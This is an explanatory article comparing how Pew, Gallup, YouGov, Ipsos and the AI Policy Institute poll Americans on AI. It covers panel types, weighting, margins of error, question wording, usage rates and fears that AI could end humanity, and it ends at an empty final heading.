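# Pew's AI surveys compared with polls by Gallup, YouGov, Ipsos and the AI Policy Institute

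## The five polling organisations and how they reach people

Polls on artificial intelligence (AI) ask samples of the public how they feel about AI, how much they use it and what they want governments to do about it. Pew Research Center, Gallup, YouGov, Ipsos and the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) regularly run such polls in the United States. Pew first asked its main question on AI in November 2021, a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Gallup, YouGov and AIPI were polling on AI by 2023.

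Their headline numbers differ widely. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 39% of US adults thought AI does more harm than good. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 56% of likely voters were more concerned about AI than excited. The two polls asked different questions and surveyed different groups of people.

These pollsters draw their respondents from panels, which are standing groups of survey takers. The pollster recruits members of a probability panel by random selection, for example from a list of home addresses, while members of an opt-in panel sign up themselves, usually online and for small rewards. Pew and Gallup use probability panels, YouGov and the AI Policy Institute use opt-in panels, and Ipsos has both.

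### Who pays, and whom they ask

The Pew Charitable Trusts, a non-profit organisation, owns Pew Research Center and provides most of its money (Pew Research Center, 2023). The Center surveys members of its American Trends Panel. Pew draws home addresses at random from a near-complete national list and invites people by post to join the panel; nobody can volunteer. Most members answer online and some by telephone. Pew surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) and 3,488 in June for *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026).

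Gallup, a private polling company, does its AI work with partners. It has run a series of surveys since 2023 with Bentley University, a business-oriented university in Massachusetts, so changes can be followed from year to year. Its survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a non-profit concerned with American competitiveness in technology, dealt more with rules and international rivalry. Vigers and Lall describe the SCSP survey as nationally representative in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*. Gallup refers readers of both surveys to the Gallup Panel, a probability panel, as the source of respondents, so the two differ more in sponsor and subject than in how Gallup finds people.

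YouGov is a London-based research company that publishes AI polls under its own name and also does fieldwork for clients. It samples adult US citizens from its opt-in panel, so its polls exclude non-citizens, whom Pew includes. YouGov asked 2,000 citizens about AI in June 2023. Its later samples were smaller, with 1,122 people in August 2025 (YouGov, 2025) and 1,099 in the spring of 2026 (YouGov, 2026).

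Ipsos, a French company, uses both opt-in and probability panels. Its AI Monitor compares attitudes in 32 countries, including the United States, using opt-in online panels. Its polls for the news agency Reuters cover only US adults, and the one reported in *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) surveyed 1,277 of them in September. Ipsos has used its American probability panel, KnowledgePanel, for some Reuters polls, but Reuters described the September poll only as online. It is safer not to count a poll as evidence from a probability panel unless Ipsos's own documents show that it used one.

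The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) is a think tank that Daniel Colson founded to advocate oversight of AI. It announced itself in 2023 with *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI*, in which it said it would "both gauge and shape public opinion" and press lawmakers to act. YouGov surveyed 1,001 voters for that poll and, two months later, 1,118 voters for AIPI's *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm*. For its June 2026 poll, AIPI wrote the questionnaire itself and surveyed 1,007 likely voters over two days, using opt-in panels supplied by Cint, a marketplace for survey respondents. Critics also object, separately from any complaint about the sample, that AIPI's wording favours its cause.

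### Weighting and the margin of error

No sample matches the population exactly, so pollsters weight their results, counting some respondents more than others to match the population on traits such as age and education. AIPI weighted its June 2026 poll on gender, race and ethnicity, education, age and 2024 presidential vote, and gave less weight to people who failed attention checks. YouGov used a longer list of traits in August 2025, including past turnout, party identification and voter registration. Its weights ranged from 0.052 to 6.269, so the most heavily weighted respondent counted about 120 times as much as the least.

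That correction has a price, and the price shows up in the margin of error: the range within which a result would usually fall if only chance in sampling were at work. For a simple random sample, in which everybody has the same chance of selection, the usual 95% margin is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share giving an answer and n is the number of people. The margin is widest when p is one half, and pollsters normally quote that case. For AIPI's 1,007 respondents it comes to 0.98 divided by 31.7, or about 3.1 percentage points.

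AIPI reports a margin of error of 4.2 points, compared with 3.1 without weighting. Weighting widens the margin because when a few respondents stand in for many people, the result depends more on who those few happened to be. A sample of about 540 people that needed no weighting would have the same 4.2-point margin. An earlier poll, *AIPI Survey*, had 1,053 respondents and a margin of 4.9 points, equivalent to about 400 people without weighting.

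YouGov publishes enough detail to check how weighting widens the margin of error. A standard approximation multiplies the squared margin by one plus the squared standard deviation of the weights, where the average weight is one. YouGov's weights had a standard deviation of 0.891, so the squared margin is multiplied by 1.79. This raises the simple margin of 2.9 points to 3.9, the figure YouGov reported.

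| Poll | People covered | Panel | Interviews | Simple random margin | Reported margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June 2026 | US adults | Probability | 3,488 | ±1.7 | ±1.8 |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | US adults | Online, type not stated | 1,277 | ±2.7 | ±3 |
| YouGov, August 2025 | Adult US citizens | Opt-in | 1,122 | ±2.9 | ±3.9 |
| AIPI, June 2026 | Likely voters | Opt-in | 1,007 | ±3.1 | ±4.2 |

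The last column does not rank the polls by accuracy. The margin of error formula starts from each person's chance of entering the sample. With a probability panel, the pollster knows the chance of selecting each address, but not the chance that someone who gets the letter will join. With an opt-in panel, the pollster knows neither. Pollsters can still compute a margin, but only by assuming that, after weighting, people who sign up for paid online surveys think like people of the same age, education and vote who never would. That assumption is risky for questions about a digital technology, because the people most comfortable online may also be the most likely to join. Change Research, an American polling firm, calls its own figure a "modeled margin of error" and warns of further error that the figure does not measure. Interviewing more people reduces random sampling error, but not error caused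 by differences between people who join and people who don't.

### How far opt-in samples go wrong

Pollsters can measure that other error by asking people things whose true answer is already known. Pew did this in 2021 with 29,937 adults, about 5,000 from each of three probability panels and three opt-in sources. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compared their answers with 28 benchmarks, mostly from government surveys, on matters such as voting, health and work. The opt-in samples were off by 5.8 points on average and the probability panels by 2.6. For samples of that size, the margin of error from chance alone is about 1.4 points. Among adults under 30, the average error was 11.2 points for the opt-in samples and 3.6 for the probability panels.

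Two of the opt-in samples did better than the probability panels on turnout in the 2020 election. They came within a point, while all three probability panels overstated it by 8 or 9 points because they contain too many politically engaged people. Pew also masked the suppliers' names and applied its own weighting to all six samples, so the study does not measure the accuracy of YouGov's or AIPI's own method. The benchmarks are facts about people's lives, such as smoking or employment. The average error on them suggests how much to distrust a figure on AI, but it cannot be used to correct that figure.

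Much of the opt-in error seems to come from what Pew calls bogus respondents, who hurry through surveys for the reward without trying to answer truthfully. Pew examined them again in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, published in August 2026 and based on a November 2024 survey of 11,114 people. The sample came originally from Cint's Lucid Marketplace, and Cint also supplies AIPI. Pew asked about four things that are almost certainly untrue of anyone: using an invented social network, receiving money from a government agency that closed in 1920, visiting the International Space Station and serving on a rare class of icebreaker. About 18% of respondents claimed at least one of them.

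People who claimed to be young or Hispanic failed most often. Pew suggests that cheats may claim these identities to improve their odds of qualifying for a survey, because researchers are short of such respondents. It does not conclude that young or Hispanic people answer badly.

Bogus respondents tend to say yes, so they distort results most when a poll asks people to agree with a statement. Suppose, as a bad case, that 18% of a sample agreed with everything. Agreement among the honest respondents would then be 51% when the poll reported 60%, which could change the conclusion, but 83% when it reported 86%, which would not. Bogus respondents also favoured whichever answer came first. Across 13 questions with randomised answer order, an option gained 7 points on average when listed first. Removing the people who failed the trap questions cut that gain to about 3 points.

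The same data showed that a poll can look accurate because its errors partly cancel. The raw sample had Donald Trump and Kamala Harris tied at 48% each, close to the true 2024 result. When Pew removed the people who had failed the trap questions, Harris led by 3 points. Genuine respondents leaned too far towards Harris, and bogus ones partly offset this by claiming to have voted for the winner. If bogus respondents behave this way in AI polls, some of the people recorded as Trump voters in an opt-in sample did not vote for him, and breakdowns by party need the same caution as those by age.

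In a December 2023 poll for *The Economist*, 20% of adults under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. Good Authority's *A viral poll result got debunked* traces the poll to YouGov's opt-in panel. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (2024) reports that only 3% agreed when Pew put the identical question to its own panel a month later. On abortion, 48% of young adults in the opt-in poll said it should be always or mostly illegal, against 23% in Pew's. The abortion gap is more worrying for AI polling, because opposition to abortion is not so rare that a few false answers could swamp the real ones. Disagreements between polls over how young adults regard AI should be read with these gaps in mind.

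### Answers written by AI

False answers are an old problem in surveys, and chatbots can now produce them too. In November 2025 Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, described a program that could complete surveys on its own. He called the threat to online surveys "potentially existential" in the abstract, which appears in the DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025).

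Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, answer that this conflates three different things: a person who gets a chatbot to help with an answer, a program that fills in a survey after a person gives it the link, and a program that operates in a survey panel unaided, builds up a history there and escapes detection. They accept that Westwood demonstrated the second but deny that anyone has shown the third at scale. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply. One of the reply's authors works for Prolific, which sells access to survey takers, and another used to advise the company.

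Prolific also paid for the largest count in this dispute. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports that the researchers flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies as probably not human, but 16% of 400 from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Their detector had made no mistakes on 249 test surveys. Westwood objected that outsiders cannot check the detector, and the study used only participants with good records, who are presumably the least likely to cheat. Pew had no such stake in its 2024 Cint sample, and its estimate was similar. It found that 1% of written answers looked like AI output, though it says it may have missed subtler ones.

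These counts rely on written text, but polls about AI mostly ask questions with fixed answers, where a click reveals little about whether a person or a chatbot responded. The research on text still helps show the direction of the error. In simulations for *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, chatbot answers were more uniform and more positive than human ones. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), AI agents that operate browsers often identified themselves and refused surveys meant for people.

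The incentive to cheat is much greater on opt-in panels than on panels like Pew's. Courtney Kennedy, who directs Pew's work on methods, calculates in Pew Research Center's *Q&A* of May 2026 that five bot accounts each completing 200 one-dollar surveys a day would earn about $30,000 a month on opt-in sites. A member of Pew's panel gets fewer than two surveys a month, at an average of $11, and cannot open a second account.

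### The replies from YouGov and AIPI

YouGov defends its use of an opt-in panel by saying that the panel is only a pool from which it selects a sample. Its technique, sample matching, starts with a random sample from a high-quality source such as a large government survey. YouGov finds the panel member who most closely resembles each person in that sample, then weights the matched group. Pew tested nine opt-in samples against its own panel in 2016. Rivers (2016), replying for YouGov in *Pew Research*, praised the study's "careful design and judicious interpretation" and said that YouGov had beaten its opt-in competitors. The result is good evidence that opt-in pollsters differ from one another, although it is ten years old and Pew has since rebuilt its panel, recruiting by post instead of telephone. Matching is also limited, as the Holocaust question showed, because it relies on the traits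 people report, so a 50-year-old who claims to be 22 is matched as a 22-year-old.

Pew concedes part of the case for opt-in polls. Kennedy accepts that opt-in and probability polls may give similar results on what all adults think about a given topic, and reserves the strongest criticism for opt-in figures on young adults and rare behaviours. In *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls*, Dimock (2026) grants that some opt-in pollsters have decent records, but complains that their methods are often too opaque for anyone to know why. Dimock is Pew's president, and Pew has its own expensive panel to defend. But Pew's tests use outside benchmarks and questions with known answers, so they are harder to dismiss than a pollster's general assurance.

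AIPI offers less evidence. In 2023 it commissioned YouGov to repeat some of its questions with the same wording and target population. In the June 2026 report, the AI Policy Institute states that the results "tracked closely" but gives no figures. The check makes it less likely that AIPI's numbers were peculiar to one supplier. But both samples came from opt-in panels, so if people who join such panels see AI differently from those who do not, or if bogus respondents agree with whatever they read, both polls would be wrong in the same direction and still match. Detecting such an error would require asking a probability panel the same questions, word for word.

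## Whether people are concerned or excited, and how many use AI

Pew has the longest record of how Americans feel about AI. Since 2021 it has asked people whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited. This is a tracking question, which Pew repeats in the same words so that changes in the answers reflect changes in opinion. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives the whole series.

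| Pew survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Almost all of the rise in concern came between December 2022 and the following summer, the months in which chatbots became famous. Pew ran the December survey about two weeks after ChatGPT's release. It changed the question's wording once, by dropping a sentence used in 2021 that described AI as computer programs that learn human tasks, such as recognizing speech. The sentence was gone by December 2022, but the concerned share had moved by only one point, so the change probably mattered little.

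### How AIPI, YouGov and Ipsos ask about feelings

The AI Policy Institute's scale runs from "mostly excited" to "mostly concerned", with "totally neutral" in the centre. In June 2026, 56% of likely voters were on the concerned side, 18% on the excited side and 19% neutral. Concern led excitement by 61% to 14% among Democrats and by 52% to 23% among Republicans.

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) asks whether people are "more excited about growth in artificial intelligence or more concerned about the risks", which suggests a reason for concern that Pew's wording leaves out. The question order also encourages concern. In AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026), this is question 24, and it comes after respondents have read about bioweapons, nuclear attacks and losing control of AI systems. Among people who took a side, however, 76% were concerned in AIPI's poll and 85% in Pew's, although the wording and order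 would be expected to make AIPI's respondents look much more worried. AIPI's "somewhat excited" option probably attracts mild enthusiasts who would tell Pew that they feel both equally. The two headline figures, 56% and 52%, are close partly by chance.

YouGov's *AI* (2026) let people choose as many feelings as they liked from a list. Cautious was the most common choice at 54%, followed by concerned (47%), skeptical (38%) and curious (31%). Hopeful and scared tied at 23%, and 16% chose excited. Because people could choose more than one feeling, the 47% includes people who are concerned but more excited. Unlike Pew's question, the list helps show how intense the worry is, since about twice as many people chose concerned as scared.

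Ipsos asks separately whether products and services that use AI make people nervous and whether they make people excited. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* (2026) groups the United States with Canada, Australia and Great Britain as countries that are more nervous and less excited than others. Because a person can report both feelings, these questions, too, measure how common each feeling is, but not which is stronger in that person.

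### What the middle option does

Many of the differences between these polls come from the middle option, which lets people avoid taking a side. Pew and YouGov both asked about AI's effect on society in early 2026. Pew found that 40% expected a negative effect and 16% a positive one, while YouGov found 46% and 31%. Pessimists outnumber optimists by five to two in Pew's poll and by three to two in YouGov's.

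Pew's middle option, "equally positive and negative", drew 31% of respondents, while YouGov's, "neither positive nor negative", drew 17%. "Neither" suits people who expect AI to make little difference, and few do. In the same YouGov survey, 61% thought AI would affect society a lot and 1% thought it would not affect it at all. Someone who expects both medical advances and mass layoffs can choose Pew's middle option but has to lean one way in YouGov's poll. The positive share is 15 points higher in YouGov's poll than in Pew's and the negative share only 6 points higher, so many of these people seem to lean towards optimism.

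The two polls also used different samples, and Pew asked about the next 20 years while YouGov gave no date. Their questions about people's own lives offer a rough check on how much these differences matter. "Neither" is a sensible answer to YouGov's question, since only 19% expected AI to affect their own lives a lot, and 28% chose it. About the same share, 27%, chose "equally" in Pew's poll. YouGov still found more optimists, 31% against Pew's 23%, so the middle option cannot fully explain the gap between the polls.

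YouGov's earlier *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked in August 2025 whether AI's benefits for society outweigh its drawbacks, this time with "about equal" as an option. A quarter of respondents favoured the benefits, between Pew's 16% and YouGov's later 31%. This also suggests that the middle option accounts for part of the gap, and the sample or the time frame for the rest.

Reuters and Ipsos ask people about AI's current impact on society. In September 2026, 39% of respondents called it negative and 11% positive, and Reuters reported that the rest were unsure or did not answer. But Ipsos reports that a majority of Americans see AI's impact on society today as "mixed", with 35% calling it negative and 10% positive. Ipsos's version is more believable because Ipsos ran the polls, and because Reuters's version would mean that half the sample had no opinion on a subject where only 13% told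 Pew they were not sure.

If so, the September result is almost the same as Gallup's 2026 result on whether AI does more harm or more good. Both questions are about the present and let people say that the good and the bad balance out.

| Poll, 2026 | Period | Negative | Positive | Middle option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, February | Next 20 years | 40% | 16% | 31% "equally" | 13% |
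| YouGov, March–April | Future, no date | 46% | 31% | 17% "neither" | 8% |
| Gallup | Now | 39% | 9% | 52% equal harm and good | – |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September | Now | 39% | 11% | 50%, including "mixed" and not sure | |

In March, Quinnipiac University (2026) asked whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives, and 55% said harm and 34% said good. The poll had no middle option, so it shows how some of Gallup's 52% might answer without one. The subject is a little different from Gallup's, but the positive share is 25 points higher than Gallup's and the negative share is 16 points higher. This again suggests that many people who choose a middle option are mildly optimistic, and that Pew's 9% "more excited" is not the share of Americans who see something good in AI.

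### Whether attitudes improved before 2026

Gallup and Pew found different trends. The share telling Gallup that AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. The share telling Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI stayed between 50% and 52% throughout. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, because even if each Gallup survey had only 1,000 interviews, the margin of error for a change between two of them would be about 4 points before weighting. Recruitment is also unlikely to explain it, since both organisations use probability panels.

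The difference in subject is a more promising explanation. Gallup asks people to judge what AI does, while Pew asks how they feel about its spread. After two years of ChatGPT, someone might decide that it had done less damage than they feared but still feel uneasy about having more of it. If enough people felt this way, Gallup's figures would dip and Pew's would not. Asking the same people both questions over several years would test this.

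Pew's flat overall trend also combines two large, opposite changes that cancel out. Among adults under 30, the share who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026, while among those aged 50 to 64 it fell from 59% to 47%. Pew Research Center publishes both series but discusses only the first. These changes do not reconcile Pew's results with Gallup's, because Gallup found negative views rising in every age group between 2025 and 2026.

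The recent souring of opinion is better supported than the earlier improvement. The share telling Quinnipiac University that they expected AI to do more harm than good in day-to-day life rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. The share telling Pew that AI will lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026, and Gallup's equivalent for the next decade rose from 73% to 79% in a single year. The exception is YouGov's February poll for *The Economist*, which found no significant change since September 2025 in what people expect AI to do to jobs or the economy (summarised in YouGov 2026). The improvement up to 2025 appears only in Gallup's surveys, where trust in businesses to use AI responsibly also rose for two years before slipping from 31% to 27%.

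### Whether young adults worry more or less than their elders

In June 2026, 55% of adults under 30 told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI, while 41% of voters aged 18 to 34 told AIPI they were concerned. Among over-65s, 59% were concerned in Pew's poll and 73% in AIPI's. AIPI calls age the widest demographic split in its study, but that split has almost disappeared in Pew's data.

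The different age bands explain very little of the gap. If people aged 30 to 34 were as concerned as Pew's 30-to-49 group overall (51%), Pew's figure for everyone aged 18 to 34 would be about 54%, which leaves a gap of 13 points.

AIPI surveyed likely voters and Pew surveyed all adults, but this could explain the gap between their results for young adults only if voters and non-voters differed by an implausibly large amount. If half of young adults are likely voters and 41% of them are concerned, then 67% of the other half would have to be concerned to produce 54% overall.

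Chance could account for more of the gap. The AI Policy Institute says its smallest groups, such as single age bands, contain roughly 200 to 400 people. If these groups are weighted as heavily as the full sample, the margin of error on the 41% is between 6 and 9 points. The true gap could easily be half the apparent one, though chance alone would rarely produce all of it.

Wording does not explain the difference well, because AIPI's phrasing would have to lower concern among the young and raise it among the old. That could happen if, for example, "growth" appeals to young people and "risks" alarms older people, but neither poll provides evidence of this.

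The type of panel is the most likely remaining cause. Pew's tests showed that opt-in samples are especially inaccurate for young adults, and that bogus respondents tend to claim to be young and pick the first answer. If AIPI's respondents saw the answers in the order AIPI prints them, the first was "mostly excited". To lower the concerned share from 54% to 41%, bogus respondents would have to make up about a quarter of the youngest group and all avoid the concerned answers. AIPI's attention checks probably keep the proportion of bogus respondents below that, but together with chance they could explain the gap.

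Other polls also divide by type of panel. In February, 48% of adults under 30 told Pew Research Center that AI's effect on society would be negative, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over. In Gallup's 2026 survey, 47% of the youngest group said AI does more harm than good, 8 points above the average. But YouGov, using its opt-in panel, found that younger adults trusted AI more than older adults did and expected it to do more good for the economy, although most younger adults still did not trust it.

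AIPI's pattern resembles Pew's from 2023, when 42% of adults under 30 and 61% of those over 65 were concerned. Young adults have since become more worried. Pew's figure for them rose by 16 points between 2024 and 2026, and Gallup's rose by 20, from 27% to 47%. Because these two probability panels found similarly large changes using different questions, they deserve more trust than one age band in an opt-in poll. Young Americans are now probably at least as worried about AI as older ones.

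### How many people use AI

Pew's February 2026 survey found that 49% of adults use chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot. The figure in 2024 was 33%, but Pew then asked whether people had "ever used" one, and asked only people who had heard of chatbots. Some weeks after the February survey, YouGov found that 65% used "AI tools". YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026) repeated the question in an overlapping week and found 63%.

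The gap is partly due to the questions asking about different things. "AI tools" is a wider category than chatbots, and the term may remind people of the AI summaries that search engines place above their results. In Pew's survey, 60% of adults said they read those summaries and another 10% were not sure, so many Americans use AI without opening a chatbot.

The other reason is that even very infrequent use can count. YouGov's 65% includes 17% who use AI tools less than once a month. Without them the figure is 48%, and it is also 48% in the second survey, almost exactly Pew's share for chatbots. YouGov offers an answer that fits someone who tried ChatGPT twice last year, but that person might well tell Pew that they do not use chatbots. Ipsos offers the answer "rarely", and its figure is higher still. According to Ipsos' *Artificial Intelligence*, the share of Americans who never use such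 tools has fallen from 26% to 17%.

| Poll, 2026 | What people use | Use at all | Use most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, February | Chatbots | 49% | 24% daily |
| YouGov, February | AI | 63% have used it | 23% regularly |
| YouGov, 31 March–2 April | AI tools | 65% | 18% daily |
| YouGov, 1–5 April | AI tools | 63% | 21% daily |
| Ipsos, spring | Chatbot-like tools | Up to 83% | 24% "often" |

The polls give different estimates of how many Americans interact with AI at all, but similar estimates of how many use it heavily. About a fifth to a quarter of adults do, whether the pollster's wording is "daily", "regularly" or "often". For most purposes, the figure for heavy use is safer to quote.

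### Use at work

The same two causes explain why Pew's and Gallup's figures for AI use at work differ. In February, 38% of employed adults told Pew that they use chatbots for tasks at work. Gallup surveyed 23,717 employees that month, and *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* (Kemp, 2026) reports that 50% used AI in their role. The surveys overlapped by three days, so growth in use cannot explain the 12-point gap. Gallup counts anyone who uses AI at work even "a few times a year", and it counts all AI, including tools built into other software. Only 28% of the employees it surveyed used AI a few times a week or more.

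In YouGov's spring poll, 55% of employed people say they use AI at work, about a fifth of them less than once a month. The poll included only about 500 employed people, too few to distinguish its figure from Gallup's. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* has the latest quarterly results, from August 2026: 53% of employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% daily. Daily use is 44% in the technology industry and 29% in finance, but no more than 17% in seven of the ten industries that Gallup reports.

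Ipsos found that 50% of employed Americans see ChatGPT or similar tools used in their workplace, up from 38% a year earlier. This figure measures something different from Gallup's 50%, because it includes workers who never use AI themselves but see colleagues use it.

### Whether users worry less

Concern about AI has not fallen as its use has spread, which is evidence against the idea that familiarity calms people. In Pew's surveys, the share of adults who use ChatGPT rose from 18% in 2023 to 44% in 2026, while the share more concerned than excited about AI was 52% in both years. Differences by age don't support the idea either. Adults under 50 are twice as likely as older adults to use ChatGPT (57% against 28%), and young adults, the heaviest adopters in that group, are the ones whose opinion of AI has worsened most.

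These comparisons are between years and age groups, so they don't show whether a given person worries less after starting to use a chatbot. Users may be less worried than non-users of the same age while bad news about jobs makes everyone more worried. Many young adults are also looking for their first jobs, which gives them a reason to worry whether or not they use AI. In Gallup's survey, the share of young adults who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62% to 75% in a year.

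People seem to judge the tools they use more kindly than they judge AI in general. In Pew's February survey, 30% of all adults said chatbots help their productivity and 5% said chatbots hurt it. Gallup found that 65% of employees whose organisations have adopted AI report a positive effect on their own productivity. The benefits employees describe are modest. In *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, Kemp (2026) reports that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, but that most notice no change in collaboration or mental effort.

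Many workers also think AI will eliminate jobs but not their own. In a June 2026 poll for the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative, Ipsos found that 6% of workers expected AI to replace their job. In the same month, 71% of adults told Pew that AI would reduce the number of jobs in the country.

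## Whether people fear that AI could end humanity

Polls in 2023 found that 76%, 46%, 22%, 9% or 4% of Americans saw AI as a danger to humanity's survival, depending on the question. Because all five figures come from the same year, changing events probably explain little of the variation. Pew Research Center's question about whether people are concerned or excited can't narrow the range, because someone worried only about jobs gives the same answer as someone worried about extinction.

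### What each pollster asked

The AI Policy Institute reported in 2023 that 76% of voters believed AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. Voters could agree with this without thinking extinction likely, because "could eventually" sets no date and humanity might survive the threat. Even someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand could honestly say yes.

YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults on 3 April 2023 how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". Of these, 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, for a total of 46%. The question is about extinction itself and not just a threat of it, but it measures how concerned people are, not how likely they think extinction is.

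Later that month, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction within 10 years and within 50 years. It estimated that 9% of adults thought this at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years. The same respondents answered both questions, so the 13-point difference comes from the time limit.

The time limit and the answer scale seem to affect the results at least as much as whether a question asks about likelihood or concern. In a second poll in April 2023, YouGov found that 44% thought AI at least somewhat likely to end the human race, almost the same as the share who were concerned. That question had no time limit, and its answer scale differed from Rethink Priorities'. Rethink Priorities offered "slightly likely" and left the people who chose it out of its 9% and 22%, but some of them might have told YouGov "somewhat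 likely".

The Argument, an online magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, and 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction. Jain (2026) reports this result in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, a headline that replaces "likely" with "could". AIPI's result suggests that a much larger share would have said yes if asked whether AI "could" end humanity.

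Quinnipiac's wording is close to AIPI's. In September 2026 it asked how concerned people were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", which is hedged twice and again does not mention extinction. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reports that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, a total of 73%.

In a poll for the news outlet Politico two weeks earlier, Public First asked 2,064 adults how big the risk is that advanced AI destroys humanity. 17% called it almost certain, 20% significant and 26% moderate (The Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026). The "two-thirds" in news reports is the sum of all three groups, and without the moderate group it falls to 37%. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, treats the larger figure as a measure of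 terror, but Public First asked people to judge the size of the risk, and someone can call a risk moderate without being afraid of it.

| Poll | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AIPI, 2023 | AI could eventually threaten human existence | 76% |
| YouGov, April 2023 | Concerned about the possibility that AI ends the human race | 46% |
| YouGov, April 2023 | AI is at least somewhat likely to end the human race | 44% |
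| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | Extinction from AI is at least moderately likely within 50 years | 22% |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | The same, within 10 years | 9% |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| Politico/Public First, September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |

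CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), another poll from that month, found that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. It does not belong in the table of people who fear extinction, because "harm" could mean anything from a traffic accident to extinction.

### How YouGov's figure has moved

YouGov has repeated its "possibility" question, so changes in its results can't be due to the wording. YouGov (2023) found 43% concerned in November of that year. The share was 36% by late 2024, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, and YouGov (2025) recorded 37% in March and 43% in June. For two samples of about 1,100 people, the margin of error on a change is between 5 and 6 points. The earlier fall of 7 points exceeds that, and the 2025 rise of 6 points only just does.

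The fall in YouGov's series partly matches Gallup's finding that opinion improved after 2023, but YouGov's low point came in the winter of 2024–25, and the two series may have moved for different reasons.

In February and March 2026, YouGov asked about a broader danger, that "a technology" will end the human race, and 41% were concerned. Because AI is a technology, this share should logically be at least as large as the share concerned about AI, but it was slightly smaller than the 43% who were concerned about AI the previous June. Worry about AI may have fallen in between, but people also tend to report more concern when a pollster names a specific cause. In YouGov's second poll of April 2023, 43% were concerned about the human race ending at all, but later in the same questionnaire 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it. The 41% is therefore a poor guide to what YouGov would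 have found if it had asked about AI.

The biggest recent change has been among liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. If liberals make up between a quarter and a third of adults, their shift alone would add 5 or 6 points to the national figure.

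Other pollsters have also found Democrats more worried than Republicans. In the Politico poll, 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60% of Trump voters. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a poll for *The Economist* on 18–21 September that asked about AI's risks in general, which 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called very serious. AIPI had found no such gap in 2023, when 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans thought AI could eventually threaten human existence. President Trump has dismissed the warnings about extinction, which may be one reason conservatives have not followed liberals in becoming more worried.

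### Where AI ranks among causes of extinction

YouGov's second poll in April 2023 asked about nine possible causes of extinction, one at a time. AI ranked fifth for concern, behind nuclear weapons and world war (66% each), a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%).

In August 2025 YouGov instead showed people a list of eleven causes and let them choose up to three as the most likely. AI, which shared an entry with robots, came fifth again but with only 16%, behind nuclear war (55%), climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%) and an asteroid (22%).

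The drop from 46% to 16% comes mostly from the format. People who rate causes one by one can be concerned about all of them, but people limited to three have to choose. The effect is clearer with alien invasion. A quarter of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about it in the 2023 poll, but 2% chose it from the 2025 list.

Competition among the listed threats also distorts comparisons between parties. 12% of Democrats picked AI from the list, compared with 18% of Republicans, which looks like the reverse of the gap in the 2026 polls. But 56% of Democrats used one of their three choices on climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans. Rethink Priorities found the same pattern in 2023 when it let respondents choose only one of five named causes, with 3% of Democrats and 6% of Republicans choosing AI. Overall, 4% chose AI and 42% chose nuclear war.

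Neither list measures how likely people think extinction is. A respondent may consider AI quite dangerous but rank three other threats above it, or may pick the most plausible cause while finding all of them far-fetched. The lists are useful mainly as a check on headlines. Close to half the public may say they are worried about AI when a pollster asks about it directly, but few consider it the chief threat to humanity.

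### Whether the answers are real opinions

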